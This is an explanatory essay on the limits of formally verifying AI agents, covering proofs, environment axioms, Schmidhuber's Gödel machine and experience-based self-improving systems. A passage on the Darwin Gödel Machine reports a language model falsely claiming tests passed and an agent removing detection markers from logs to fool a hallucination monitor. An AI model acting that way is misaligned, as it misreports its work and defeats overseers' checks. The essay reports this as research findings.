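# Can an agent acting in the real world be described in a fully formal way?

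## What would a fully formal account of an agent contain?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts in it, such as a warehouse robot or a program that trades shares. For some agents, engineers want not only good test results but also a proof that the agent will never do a certain thing, such as drive into a wall. Such a proof needs a formal account, which describes the agent and its environment in a formal language, with axioms from which statements about behaviour follow by fixed rules. In the most ambitious designs, the agent would do the proving itself. The Gödel machine, for example, is a proposed program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

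One argument against all of this starts from the fact that a proof about what an agent will bring about needs premises about the world around the agent. According to the argument, neither the agent nor its designers can ever have all of those premises, or know that the ones they have are true. To judge this argument, a reader needs to know what a premise does in a proof and which premises a proof about an agent needs.

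### Axioms, proofs and models

An axiom is a sentence that a reasoner assumes without proof. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. A theorem is the last sentence of a formal proof. For example, one rule lets a reasoner infer "the ground gets wet" from "if it rains, the ground gets wet" and "it rains". The rules depend only on the form of the sentences, so a computer can check every step without any information about the weather.

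Good rules of inference are sound, meaning that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Classical Logic*, 2000). Each step preserves truth, so a proof of any length does too. But the proof doesn't derive its axioms, and no later step shows whether they are true. Someone who checks the whole proof learns only that the conclusion is true if the axioms are.

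Geometry provides a precedent for separating a formal theory from the claim that it describes the world. Readers of Euclid had taken his axioms as a description of space. In the nineteenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* recounts, geometers constructed structures that satisfy his other axioms but violate the one about parallel lines. Euclid's theorems still followed from his axioms, but whether physical space obeys the parallel axiom became a question to answer by measurement.

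Those structures are models in the logician's sense. A model of a set of axioms is an interpretation of their terms that makes all the axioms true. The axioms pick out the class of all their models, and a theorem is true in every one of them. In engineering, and ordinarily in work on robots and AI, a model is instead a description of some part of the world, often in equations, so it is a theory rather than a structure that satisfies one. Such a model also usually simplifies, for instance by treating a solid body as a point with mass.

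Both senses are involved when an engineer writes equations for a robot on a floor. If the equations are right, the real robot and floor are a logician's model of them, so every theorem that follows from the equations is true of that robot. If the equations are wrong, the theorems are still true of every structure that satisfies the equations, but the real robot and floor are not such a structure.

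### What the account has to describe

An agent and its environment affect each other in a loop. At each step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ that usually reveals only part of that state. The agent's program π computes an action from the observations so far, aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ). The laws of the environment, written as a function f, give the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), which produces the next observation. If designers cannot predict a single next state, f can give a set of possible ones.

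*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes this loop almost literally. The robot makes a control decision, moves for a while according to differential equations, and repeats this any number of times. The time between two decisions needs an upper limit ε, because without one the controller might never run and the robot would not be safe.

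A complete formal account of such a loop would contain five things:

1. the agent's program, exactly as it runs;
2. its hardware, including how fast the processor computes, how accurately the sensors measure, and what the motors and brakes do on command;
3. the laws by which the environment changes, with and without the agent's interference;
4. the present state of the environment, to which those laws apply;
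5. the requirement, a formula that separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour.

Designers write the program and the requirement, but they have to find out the laws and the present state, which supply the environment axioms (the premises about how the environment responds to the agent's actions). Hardware falls in between, since people build it to a specification but it heats up and wears like any other object. An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it reasons about, and smaller than that environment, so its program also runs on a piece of the environment.

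One can often prove things about a program without describing its environment. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. They explain that the correctness of ordinary software is relative to a fixed and known machine model, whereas robots and other AI systems work in environments that are "at best partially known by the system designer".

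A formal account that leaves out an agent's environment usually leaves out what the requirement is about. Jackson argues in *The meaning of requirements* that software requirements concern the part of the world where people observe and evaluate the machine's effects. For lift-control software, that part includes the floors and the shaft. Passengers want the lift to arrive, but the program only sends signals, so a proof that the lift arrives also needs premises about motors, cables and doors.

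Researchers tend to prove one part of the list formally and argue informally about the rest. Before Mitsch and colleagues, another group used a proof assistant to show that a C program correctly implements a standard obstacle-avoidance algorithm, but worked out the algorithm's effect on a robot's motion with pen and paper. Mitsch and colleagues gave a formal proof that covers both the algorithm and the motion. Together, the two results cover the code, the algorithm and the robot's motion, but both still rest on assumptions about the machinery and the surroundings.

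### The conditional guarantee

A theorem about an agent is therefore a conditional guarantee. Russell and colleagues give its general form as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." An agent with such a guarantee can still turn out badly in two ways.

The theorem is a conditional, so it remains true even if the assumption φ is false. But in that case it implies nothing about whether the agent will satisfy ψ.

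An agent can also satisfy ψ when ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and colleagues use an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. It will dump the dirt, clean it up, and dump it again. A requirement that the floor be clean would have been better than one about the amount of dirt collected. The two problems can also combine, when satisfying ψ becomes harmful once φ fails.

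Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification is showing that a system meets its formal requirement, which Russell and colleagues phrase as "Did I build the system right?" Validation is checking that the requirement and the assumptions fit what people want and what the world is like, or "Did I build the right system?" Verification can end in a proof, but validation can't in the same sense, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against, and φ has to be checked against the floor of a real building, which is not a formula. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer document with much of the same text, proposes research on a general theory that would link functional specifications to physical states of affairs. Its inclusion as a research goal suggests that little of this link is formal so far.

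### A cart on a wet floor

A small example has all of these parts. A cart moves in a straight line at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Its program is a single instruction to brake fully, starting immediately, until the cart stops. The environment axiom is that braking reduces the speed at a constant rate b. The requirement is that the cart never touches the obstacle.

At time t the speed is v − bt, which reaches zero when t = v/b. Adding up the distance covered until then gives

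∫₀^(v/b) (v − bt) dt = v²/2b.

If the cart is moving at 10 m/s and brakes at b = 5 m/s², it stops in two seconds, after travelling 10 m. If the obstacle is 12 m away, the cart is provably safe.

A second proof is closer to what theorem-proving software does. Let x be the distance covered so far and u the current speed. As the cart brakes, x grows at the same rate as u²/2b shrinks, so the sum x + u²/2b stays constant. It starts at 0 + 100/10 = 10. Since u²/2b cannot be negative, x can never exceed 10, and the obstacle is at 12. A quantity that stays constant throughout a motion, or a condition that stays true, is called an invariant. Mitsch and colleagues use an equivalent invariant for their robot among stationary obstacles: the distance to the obstacle is always greater than u²/2b.

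If someone mops the floor, the wheels grip less well and the cart slows at only 2.5 m/s². From 10 m/s, it needs 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 m to stop, but the obstacle is 12 m away. It reaches the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 12) = √40 ≈ 6.3 m/s, with 40% of its original kinetic energy left.

The axiom "b = 5" was false. Every step of the proof is valid, and the formula v²/2b, with the correct value of b, gives 20 m and predicts the crash. Mitsch and colleagues leave b as a symbol in their theorem, which holds for every positive value. They suggest that users fill in either the minimum specification of the brakes or the braking power that the current terrain allows. They write that formal verification can show the absence of bugs in a model, "but cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

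The size of an axiom's error also matters. The cart stops in time as long as b is greater than 100/24, about 4.2 m/s², so a slightly damp floor would have made the axiom false without doing any harm. A proof can also depend on a premise that nobody noticed was missing, as this one did in assuming that the brakes act at once. Mitsch and colleagues add a term for the delay ε before the robot's next decision, which equals εv if the cart does not speed up during the delay. At 10 m/s, the cart travels 2 m in a delay of 0.2 seconds, which uses up the whole margin even on a dry floor with perfect brakes.

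A cart that never leaves its parking place also meets the requirement to touch no obstacle, but it does no useful work. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove that their robot is safe and that, under stated conditions, it can still reach its goals.

Proofs of this type now cover more than simple controllers. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), which applies a later version of the prover that Mitsch and colleagues used, lists six completed proofs of between 2,446 and 25,689 steps, the slowest of which took about 21 seconds. Once people have set up a proof, a machine can complete the deductive steps quickly, but more computing time on those steps would not reveal whether the road is wet.

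An accident similar to the cart's happened at Warsaw Airport on 14 September 1993. An Airbus A320 landed in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds because the system had not registered the landing. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust, which would be catastrophic in the air. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) reports that the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank, and that two people died. The inquiry found that the braking software had worked as specified, according to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software-engineering textbook. The Warsaw case involved no theorem, but the gap was in the same place as in the cart's. The specification was adequate only if the signals reaching the computer showed whether the aircraft was on the ground,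 and for nine seconds they did not.

### Four ways to lack an axiom

In the cart's case one number was wrong, and a glance at the floor would have put it right. An argument that nobody can ever have the axioms of a complex environment needs more than that. It could mean any of four things:

1. The axioms are unknown. Some law or fact that affects the outcome has escaped everyone, like a film of water that nobody has seen.
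2. They are too many to write. Each might be easy to discover, but water, oil, sand, a worn brake pad and a hand on the cart all affect braking, and the list goes on.
3. They are impossible to use. Somebody has written them all down, but the agent cannot store them, or cannot derive anything useful from them in the time it has.
4. They are impossible to confirm. The agent has them and can use them, and they may even be true, but no observation establishes that they are. A cart that has braked at 5 m/s² a thousand times has not yet braked the next time.

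These are different claims, and one can hold without the others. The rules of chess are known, short and beyond doubt, yet nobody has derived from them whether White can force a win. Chess players lack only the ability to work out everything that follows from the rules. A lucky guess about the floor is true, short and easy to compute with, but unconfirmed. A faster computer would help with chess, where measurement is no use, but it could not show whether the guess was right. Measurement would help with that.

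The claims also have different consequences. If the axioms are unknown or too many to write, there is no complete account to reason from. If they are only impossible to confirm, a complete and true account might exist, and its theorems would hold of the real agent, although nobody could be certain of this. To justify the word "never", the argument has to show that at least one of the four claims involves an obstacle that no further measuring, writing or computing would remove.

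## How would an agent that acts only on proofs work?

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the Gödel machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and revised his description of it until 2006. The machine has to prove that a rewrite of its own code is worth making, so it needs a formal account of itself and its environment in its memory. Schmidhuber lists the kinds of axiom this account would contain, so we can ask where each kind would come from.

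### From a candidate rewrite to a switch

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for better software and may propose changes to any part of the machine's program, including the solver and itself. Designers supply a utility function u, which measures success. In the standard case, u is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

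A change goes through four steps:

1. The proof searcher runs a short program, which Schmidhuber calls a proof technique. The proof technique writes a candidate rewrite into memory and starts a proof.
2. It extends the proof line by line. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the present contents of some part of memory. There is no other way to add a line, so an invalid step cannot get in.
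3. A checking routine compares the latest line with a fixed pattern, the target theorem.
4. If the line matches and there is still time to act on it, the machine changes a single bit, the switchbit, from 0 to 1 and hands control to the rewrite.

The target theorem has the form

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

Here s stands for the contents of the machine's own memory, Env for the state of the environment, and t₁ for a time slightly in the future, because checking takes time. The left side is the utility of switching to the rewrite at t₁. The right side is the utility of keeping the current software, which would keep searching for other rewrites.

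The proof only has to establish which of the two utilities is larger. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Installing the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove that doing so gives the higher utility without calculating either one.

Step 2 lets the machine record the contents of its memory because sensor readings arrive there. The machine can therefore use an observation as a premise without deriving it. But an observation concerns only one moment, so a law about how the environment behaves at all times has to come from the axioms.

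### Six classes of axiom

Schmidhuber divides the axioms into six classes:

1. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
2. Reward axioms define which inputs count as reward or punishment, and what computing and acting cost.
3. Environment axioms restrict how the environment can respond to the machine's outputs.
4. Uncertainty axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus and probability theory, with which the machine reasons about uncertain future events.
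5. Initial state axioms describe the contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own program.
6. Utility axioms define u.

One of the reward axioms in the paper is

∀t₁ ∀t₂: [(t₁ < t₂) ∧ (t₁ ≥ 1) ∧ (t₂ ≤ T) ∧ (s₁₇:₁₈(t₂) = '11')] → [R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3].

T is the last step of the machine's life, s₁₇:₁₈ is the pair of bits at positions 17 and 18 in memory, which only an outside input can change, and R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward between times t₁ and t₂. The formula means that the total reward goes up by 3 whenever both bits are 1.

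Nobody needs to investigate the world to know that this axiom is true, because the designers decided what would count as reward. They also chose the utility function and loaded the initial program. A program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs can print their own text. The uncertainty axioms are ordinary mathematics.

The hardware axioms are a little less secure, because they describe an abstract processor and physical processors sometimes make errors. Schmidhuber suggests a version of the machine that treats its own hardware as probabilistic, and no theorem would be certain in that version. The remaining axioms describe the environment, which the designers neither built nor defined.

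### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main result is a global optimality theorem. It assumes that the utility function can be stated formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine carries out a rewrite after proving a target theorem, running that rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another rewrite.

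The right side of the target theorem is the utility of keeping the present software, which already includes the benefit of any rewrite that software would later find. If a much better rewrite were due in an hour, waiting would be worth more than switching, and the machine could not prove the target theorem. The same reasoning covers later changes, because a rewrite that would lead the machine to ruin itself next year has low utility today.

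"Globally optimal" has a narrower meaning here than usual. The chosen rewrite is better than what this searcher would find in the time it has, though a program the searcher would never reach might be better still. The machine also has to ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, including some that are unprovable because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Consistency is also a weaker condition than truth. The axiom about the cart's brakes was consistent with the rest of the proof, but false on a wet floor. A Gödel machine with that axiom might prove that braking later saves time, rewrite its program accordingly, and hit the obstacle. The theorem therefore guarantees that a rewrite is useful if the machine proves it useful and the axioms are true of the machine and its environment.

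The guarantee is also relative to the utility function, u. The machine can replace u only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the present u. Schmidhuber points out that this rules out a switch to a bogus function that promises huge rewards for nothing. The same requirement would also preserve a function that the designers got wrong. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, are sceptical of proof-based approaches to safety because such a system might optimise itself perfectly towards a flawed goal.

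### How much should the environment axioms allow?

Schmidhuber claims that, if the hardware and the assumptions about the environment can be formalized, "obviously one can fully axiomatize everything that is needed" to reason about the machine's past and future states. This is hard to dispute as a claim about notation, because any assumption that engineers can state precisely can be written in a formal language. But he takes the assumptions as given, and they can be false even when written in logic.

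He allows axioms that specify only that the environment follows some unknown probability distribution μ from a set M. M could contain anything from a single, completely predictable course of events to every distribution that a computer could calculate. A wider M is more likely to include the real environment, so it may seem safer to unsure designers, but it also has a drawback, which a small example shows.

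Suppose a robot earns one unit of reward for each parcel it delivers. It plans its route each morning and operates for 100 days. Its current program takes a long route and delivers 10 parcels a day. One candidate rewrite always takes a shortcut through a door. The robot then delivers 14 parcels a day if the door is open, but only 6 if it is locked, because it has to turn back. A second candidate tries the shortcut on the first day and then uses whichever route is better. M contains two environments, one in which the door is always open and one in which it is always locked. To keep the sums simple, assume that the searcher would find no other rewrites.

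| Program | Parcels if the door is open | Parcels if the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always the shortcut | 1,400 | 600 |
| One-day trial | 1,400 | 996 |

Suppose a proof has to hold for every distribution in M, as in Schmidhuber's sample theorem about future inputs, which begins "for all μ in M". Then the robot cannot prove that the shortcut is better, because it is worse in one of the two environments. The robot cannot justify the trial either, because in that environment the trial would reduce the total from 1,000 parcels to 996, even though it could gain 400 parcels in the other.

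Designers could narrow M to the environment with the open door. The proof is then trivial, since 1,400 is greater than 1,000. But if the door is locked, the robot will install the shortcut program and deliver 400 fewer parcels than before, even though the proof is valid.

They could also give each environment a probability, which fits Schmidhuber's definition of utility as an expected value. Let w be the probability that the door is open. The shortcut's expected total is 600 + 800w, which exceeds 1,000 if w is greater than one half. The trial's expected total is 996 + 404w, which exceeds 1,000 if w is greater than about 1%. Such a prior makes useful rewrites provable again. But w is another environment axiom that somebody has to choose. The theorem also concerns an average over two buildings, although the robot works in only one of them.

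The robot can also use its observations as lines in a proof. If its camera records an open door, that record rules out the environment in which the door is always locked, so the robot can prove that the shortcut is better for the rest of its life. But if the caretaker locks the door every weekend, the real building was never in M, and the robot has reached a false conclusion from a true observation and a false axiom.

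If M is very broad, the difficulty affects almost every rewrite that changes the agent's behavior. An M that contains every computable distribution includes environments that reward the agent only as long as it behaves as before. It also includes an environment that never gives any reward, where no rewrite can be strictly better unless it reduces computation that the reward axioms penalize. Schmidhuber offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which solves the problem for the environment without rewards but not for those that stop rewarding the agent when it changes. If a proof must cover all of M, the rewrites that remain provable are mostly internal, like the faster subroutine.

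Schmidhuber's own everyday example shows how much an ordinary proof would assume. It is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. Schmidhuber expects that an agent could easily prove that it should leave for the supermarket now. It could if it took as axioms that the shop keeps its hours, has food and is within reach, but any of these can fail in a wide M.

### Powerful axioms or an intractable search

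Even true axioms are of little use if the machine cannot find the proofs that follow from them. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which Schmidhuber himself co-wrote, argues that to find suitable rewrites, a Gödel machine needs either very powerful axioms, which would take "tremendous foresight from the programmer", or a search that would probably take too much computation to complete.

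Schmidhuber's initial search method gives a proof technique of length l a K⁻ˡ share of the search time, where K is the number of possible instructions. With 10 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰. If that technique needs a millisecond to produce its proof, the search may take around 10¹⁷ seconds, or three billion years. Schmidhuber proves that the method is as fast as the best proof technique up to a constant factor, but in this example the constant is about 10²⁰.

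Extra axioms can shorten the search. If the designers add a few helpful theorems as axioms, so that a technique of only five instructions is enough, the same calculation gives 100 seconds. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems designers should add. He also lets the machine reuse techniques that have already worked, which makes later proofs faster to find but doesn't help with the first one. A short list of axioms is easy to write, but the search may then be impossible. To make it feasible, designers have to anticipate what the machine will need.

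Nivel and colleagues add that the target theorem is extremely hard to prove, because it has to account for all the later rewrites that a change makes possible. They also say the design doesn't indicate which part of the software to improve, because it applies to any software.

In 2013, Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, was trying to build a Gödel machine. In an interview with MIRI, an AI safety research institute (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*), he described Sleight, a system in which a running program could inspect and change itself at about 50 million points per second. He considered that part solved. He was still encoding the system's own rules of operation inside it, and he named Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, as a possible obstacle. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language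 Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical self-improving systems have since replaced proof-based guarantees with statistical estimates.

### Judging changes by experience

Along with their objection, Nivel and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA). An AERA system starts with a small amount of hand-written code and builds many small models of cause and effect. When a prediction fails, or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the system forms new models of what it has just observed and tries them out. A new model starts with a low reliability rating, so it has little influence until its predictions have come true often enough. If a model leads to bad results, the system removes it and tries several replacements. The system keeps the best models available, without requiring proof that any change is optimal.

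In the harder of two experiments, a prototype watched about 20 hours of people interviewing each other about recycling, or roughly 8,000 turns of conversation. It then played interviewer or interviewee with a human partner. When one interviewee deliberately gave long answers, which the prototype had not seen before, it interrupted to keep the interview within its time limit. Nivel and colleagues inspected the videos themselves and reported that it made no errors. This is good evidence that a system can learn a complicated task without proving anything, but an error in an interview would have done little harm.

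They also restrict the architecture to missions that do not require strictly deterministic behaviour, and they do not allow the system to rewrite the part that manages its motivations. They admit that the system's changes would be useless if it had too little input to learn from, for example in a deceptive or hostile environment.

Steunebrink and his co-authors generalised the approach under the name experience-based AI, with AERA as a proof of concept. One of his reasons was that designers cannot describe the environment in all its complexity, as he explained in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a talk with the same title as the AERA report, lists five properties that every self-modification should have. It should be:

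- fine-grained, so that each change affects only a small piece of the system;
- additive, so that new pieces join the old ones instead of overwriting them;
- tentative;
- rated over time;
- revertible.

He calls the result a backward-looking "proof" of improvement. A Gödel machine must prove that a change will help before making it, whereas an experience-based system makes the change on a small scale and then checks whether it helped.

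### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented attempt to do this with language models is the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, even an extra testing tool, which seems an obvious improvement to a programming agent, might confuse an agent that works with a different set-up. The system therefore tests each change instead of proving that it helps.

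Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine consists of a fixed language model and Python code containing its instructions, tools and workflow. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent examines the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

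Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains tasks in existing Python projects, and Polyglot contains tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one feature removed. The scores below are for the best agents, on subsets of the benchmarks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
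| Full procedure | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Scores on SWE-bench rose by 30 percentage points when improved agents wrote the later changes, and by 19 when the starting agent wrote every change. Keeping the archive mattered more than letting improved agents write the changes, because without the archive one bad change held back every later agent.

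The best agents had better editing tools and made several attempts at a task before choosing among them. Some of the improvement carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from reporting that tests had passed when it hadn't run them, which sometimes happened with very long inputs. To detect this, they had the code add special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool's output. They hid the detection code from the agents and told the agents not to change the markers.

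One agent achieved a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, so the detector found nothing even though the fault was still there. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without such a trick. This gaming reportedly happened more often when the agents could see the detection code.

A proof would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the detector's score, removing the markers would be a provable improvement. The fault lay in the requirement, as it did with the robot vacuum cleaner. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that, for self-referential systems, better measures alone cannot close the gap between the measured score and the real objective. It recommends limiting the evaluations and the number of proposed changes.

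Most of the 2026 successors change how the search chooses or makes its edits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases an edit on several tasks, or on how another agent handled the same task, instead of on one failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed rules for keeping and choosing parents. Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure they use to make modifications.

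The reported scores have risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% and 78.3% for two later systems on a 60-task version of SWE-bench Verified. These systems used different language models, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better self-modification. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole line of work, that a higher score at the end of a run does not establish that any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it.

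### What is lost without proof

A proof can evaluate a rewrite before anyone runs it. Schmidhuber notes that for an agent with only one life, a full test of a single program would take up that whole life. Zhang and colleagues could test rewrites by running them because their tasks were short, repeatable and confined to an isolated computing environment. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the generated agents could still edit code, and the procedure discarded the rest. A robot can go back to its old code after a bad rewrite, but this does not repair physical damage the rewrite has caused, such as damage from a fall down the stairs.

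A proof also covers every situation its axioms allow, whereas a test covers only a sample. For example, the best agent on the Polyglot benchmark solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. Chance may explain part of the difference. Choosing the top scorer among many agents on a few tasks also favours agents that happen to suit those tasks.

The third loss is that a benchmark score measures one agent at one time, while a target theorem takes into account every change the rewritten machine will later make to itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore have to assume that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself.

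The Gödel machine never had certainty about the real environment, so that certainty is not among the losses. In the delivery robot example, a one-day trial shows whether the door is open that day, which no deduction from the original M can show. To rely on the shortcut the next day, the robot's designers still have to assume that the caretaker will not lock the door overnight, and that assumption is an environment axiom even if nobody has written it down.

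## Could anyone write down the axioms of a real environment?

The delivery robot's designers needed an axiom about one door. If the robot worked on a public street, they would also need axioms about drivers, dogs, roadworks and the weather. The argument that designers can never have enough of them has three steps:

1. A proof about what an agent will bring about needs premises about the environment.
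2. For a complex environment, nobody can supply all of these premises.
3. So no proof about outcomes in a complex environment is unconditional.

### What the argument needs

Step 1 applies to agents as it does to the lift software, which only sends signals. Jilk (2016) argues in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that finding out which actions lead to acceptable outcomes requires working backward from the outcomes, and that this takes a model of the world.

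Researchers who work on proof-based agents accept this first step. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that an agent much like a Gödel machine can justify minor changes to itself "under certain assumptions about the external world".

A proof about software can leave much about a mission unproved, as the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars shows. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) reports that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. They proved nothing about the descent through the atmosphere, or even about a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software.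 On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Step 3 depends on step 2 as well as step 1. A theorem with premises about the environment is always conditional, but someone who knows that the premises are true can assert the conclusion without the condition. Step 2 is the claim that no one is in this position.

"All" in step 2 could mean everything that is true of the environment, or only everything that the proof needs. Nobody could write down everything that is true of a street, but it doesn't follow that nobody could write down everything a proof needs, which is the claim the argument requires. The proof about the cart used its speed, its braking rate and the distance to the obstacle, but not the colour of the floor. Jilk writes that validating rules for an agent's behaviour requires "successful and complete models of the world". The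 main point in dispute is whether the models have to be complete.

### Three versions

Steunebrink gave the Future of Life Institute two reasons, besides the complexity of the environment, for distrusting proofs. The first is that "we cannot foresee what environments the agent will find itself in". The second is that the agent will lack the energy, time and inputs to do the optimal thing. This second reason would apply even if the designers had written down every axiom.

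In their report on the AERA architecture, Steunebrink and his co-authors qualify the claim. They assume that the environment changes continuously and may enter states that neither the system nor its designers have observed. But they also assume that its laws keep it stable long enough for a system to see the same things happen more than once. Without such regularities, the system could not learn from experience. They also make an exception for components such as motors and speech recognisers, whose immediate surroundings engineers can define well.

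Jilk goes further and concludes that "absolute guarantees of only Good outcomes are completely ruled out". He is writing about general AI, a system that can operate in any environment, and he wants researchers to stop using words like "guarantee" and "prove" about its safety. (He also proves that no automatic procedure can check every agent against a set of rules, but that result is about programs rather than environments.) He accepts that formal methods can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain.

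Dickson makes a more modest claim. He expects that, in the near term, the best available guarantees will cover "rough approximations" of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. He thinks AI will help find proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help model and measure the world, a task experts have already spent decades on. He allows that a superintelligence might manage it, but too late to help against the threats that worry him.

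If Dickson is right, designers lack the axioms now, but that is no reason to think they always will. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not merely practical. To tell which description fits, we have to examine at least four separate obstacles that designers face.

### Laws that nobody knows or can solve

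Dickson writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets. This needs qualifying for physics, because many physicists think the known particles and forces account for everything matter does under everyday conditions. But nobody can calculate how a tyre grips a wet road from the laws of those particles and forces, so engineers measure the grip and use the result as a separate law. They mostly lack the ability to use the axioms, like a chess player who knows the rules but can't work out the best move.

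In biology, much of the necessary knowledge is missing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker estimated that proofs about biological harm would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and said that about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Computing power is also insufficient. Dickson reports that in 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of activity in a single cell of two billion atoms. They chose a minimal cell to make the problem easier. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and an infection can take years to do its damage.

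Dickson believes that only a simulation of the whole body could precisely predict how a new virus would affect a person. A commenter on his essay points out that advocates of proof had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Without simulating the body or knowing any biology, engineers could prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a fixed list. But the machine could still make harmful sequences that nobody has listed.

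Human behaviour is harder still. Jilk notes that an agent's effects on people depend on psychology and sociology, whose models are far less successful than those of physics. How much this matters depends on the requirement. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, can stop within half a second, and must not be moving when it touches anyone. The fastest sprinters reach a little over 12 m/s, so in half a second a person covers at most about 6.3 m and the robot at most 0.5 m. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 7 m, it will stop before they touch. The designers need to know how fast people can run, but not where they want to go or why. But the robot will hardly ever move in a busy corridor.

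For requirements that depend on what people will believe, the laws are unknown, and no simple bound like the speed limit takes their place. Dickson considers a proof that a chatbot's answers will never misinform anyone. The user might post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the designers would not know whose minds to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead when someone presents it out of context.

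### Measurements that are never good enough

Besides the laws, a proof needs the present state of the environment, which can take an enormous amount of data to describe for complex systems. Dickson cites a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping just one whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Collecting more data may not help for long if small errors grow. Suppose that an error in an object's measured position doubles every second. If the error at the start is e₀, the error after t seconds is

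e(t) = e₀ · 2ᵗ.

After 20 seconds the factor is 2²⁰, or about a million, so an error of 1 mm has become about 1 km. Each further second of prediction requires twice the precision. A measurement a thousand times better, with an error of 0.001 mm, therefore delays the 1 km error by only about 10 seconds, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Even if someone measured the position to within the width of an atom, the prediction would be 1 km out after about 43 seconds.

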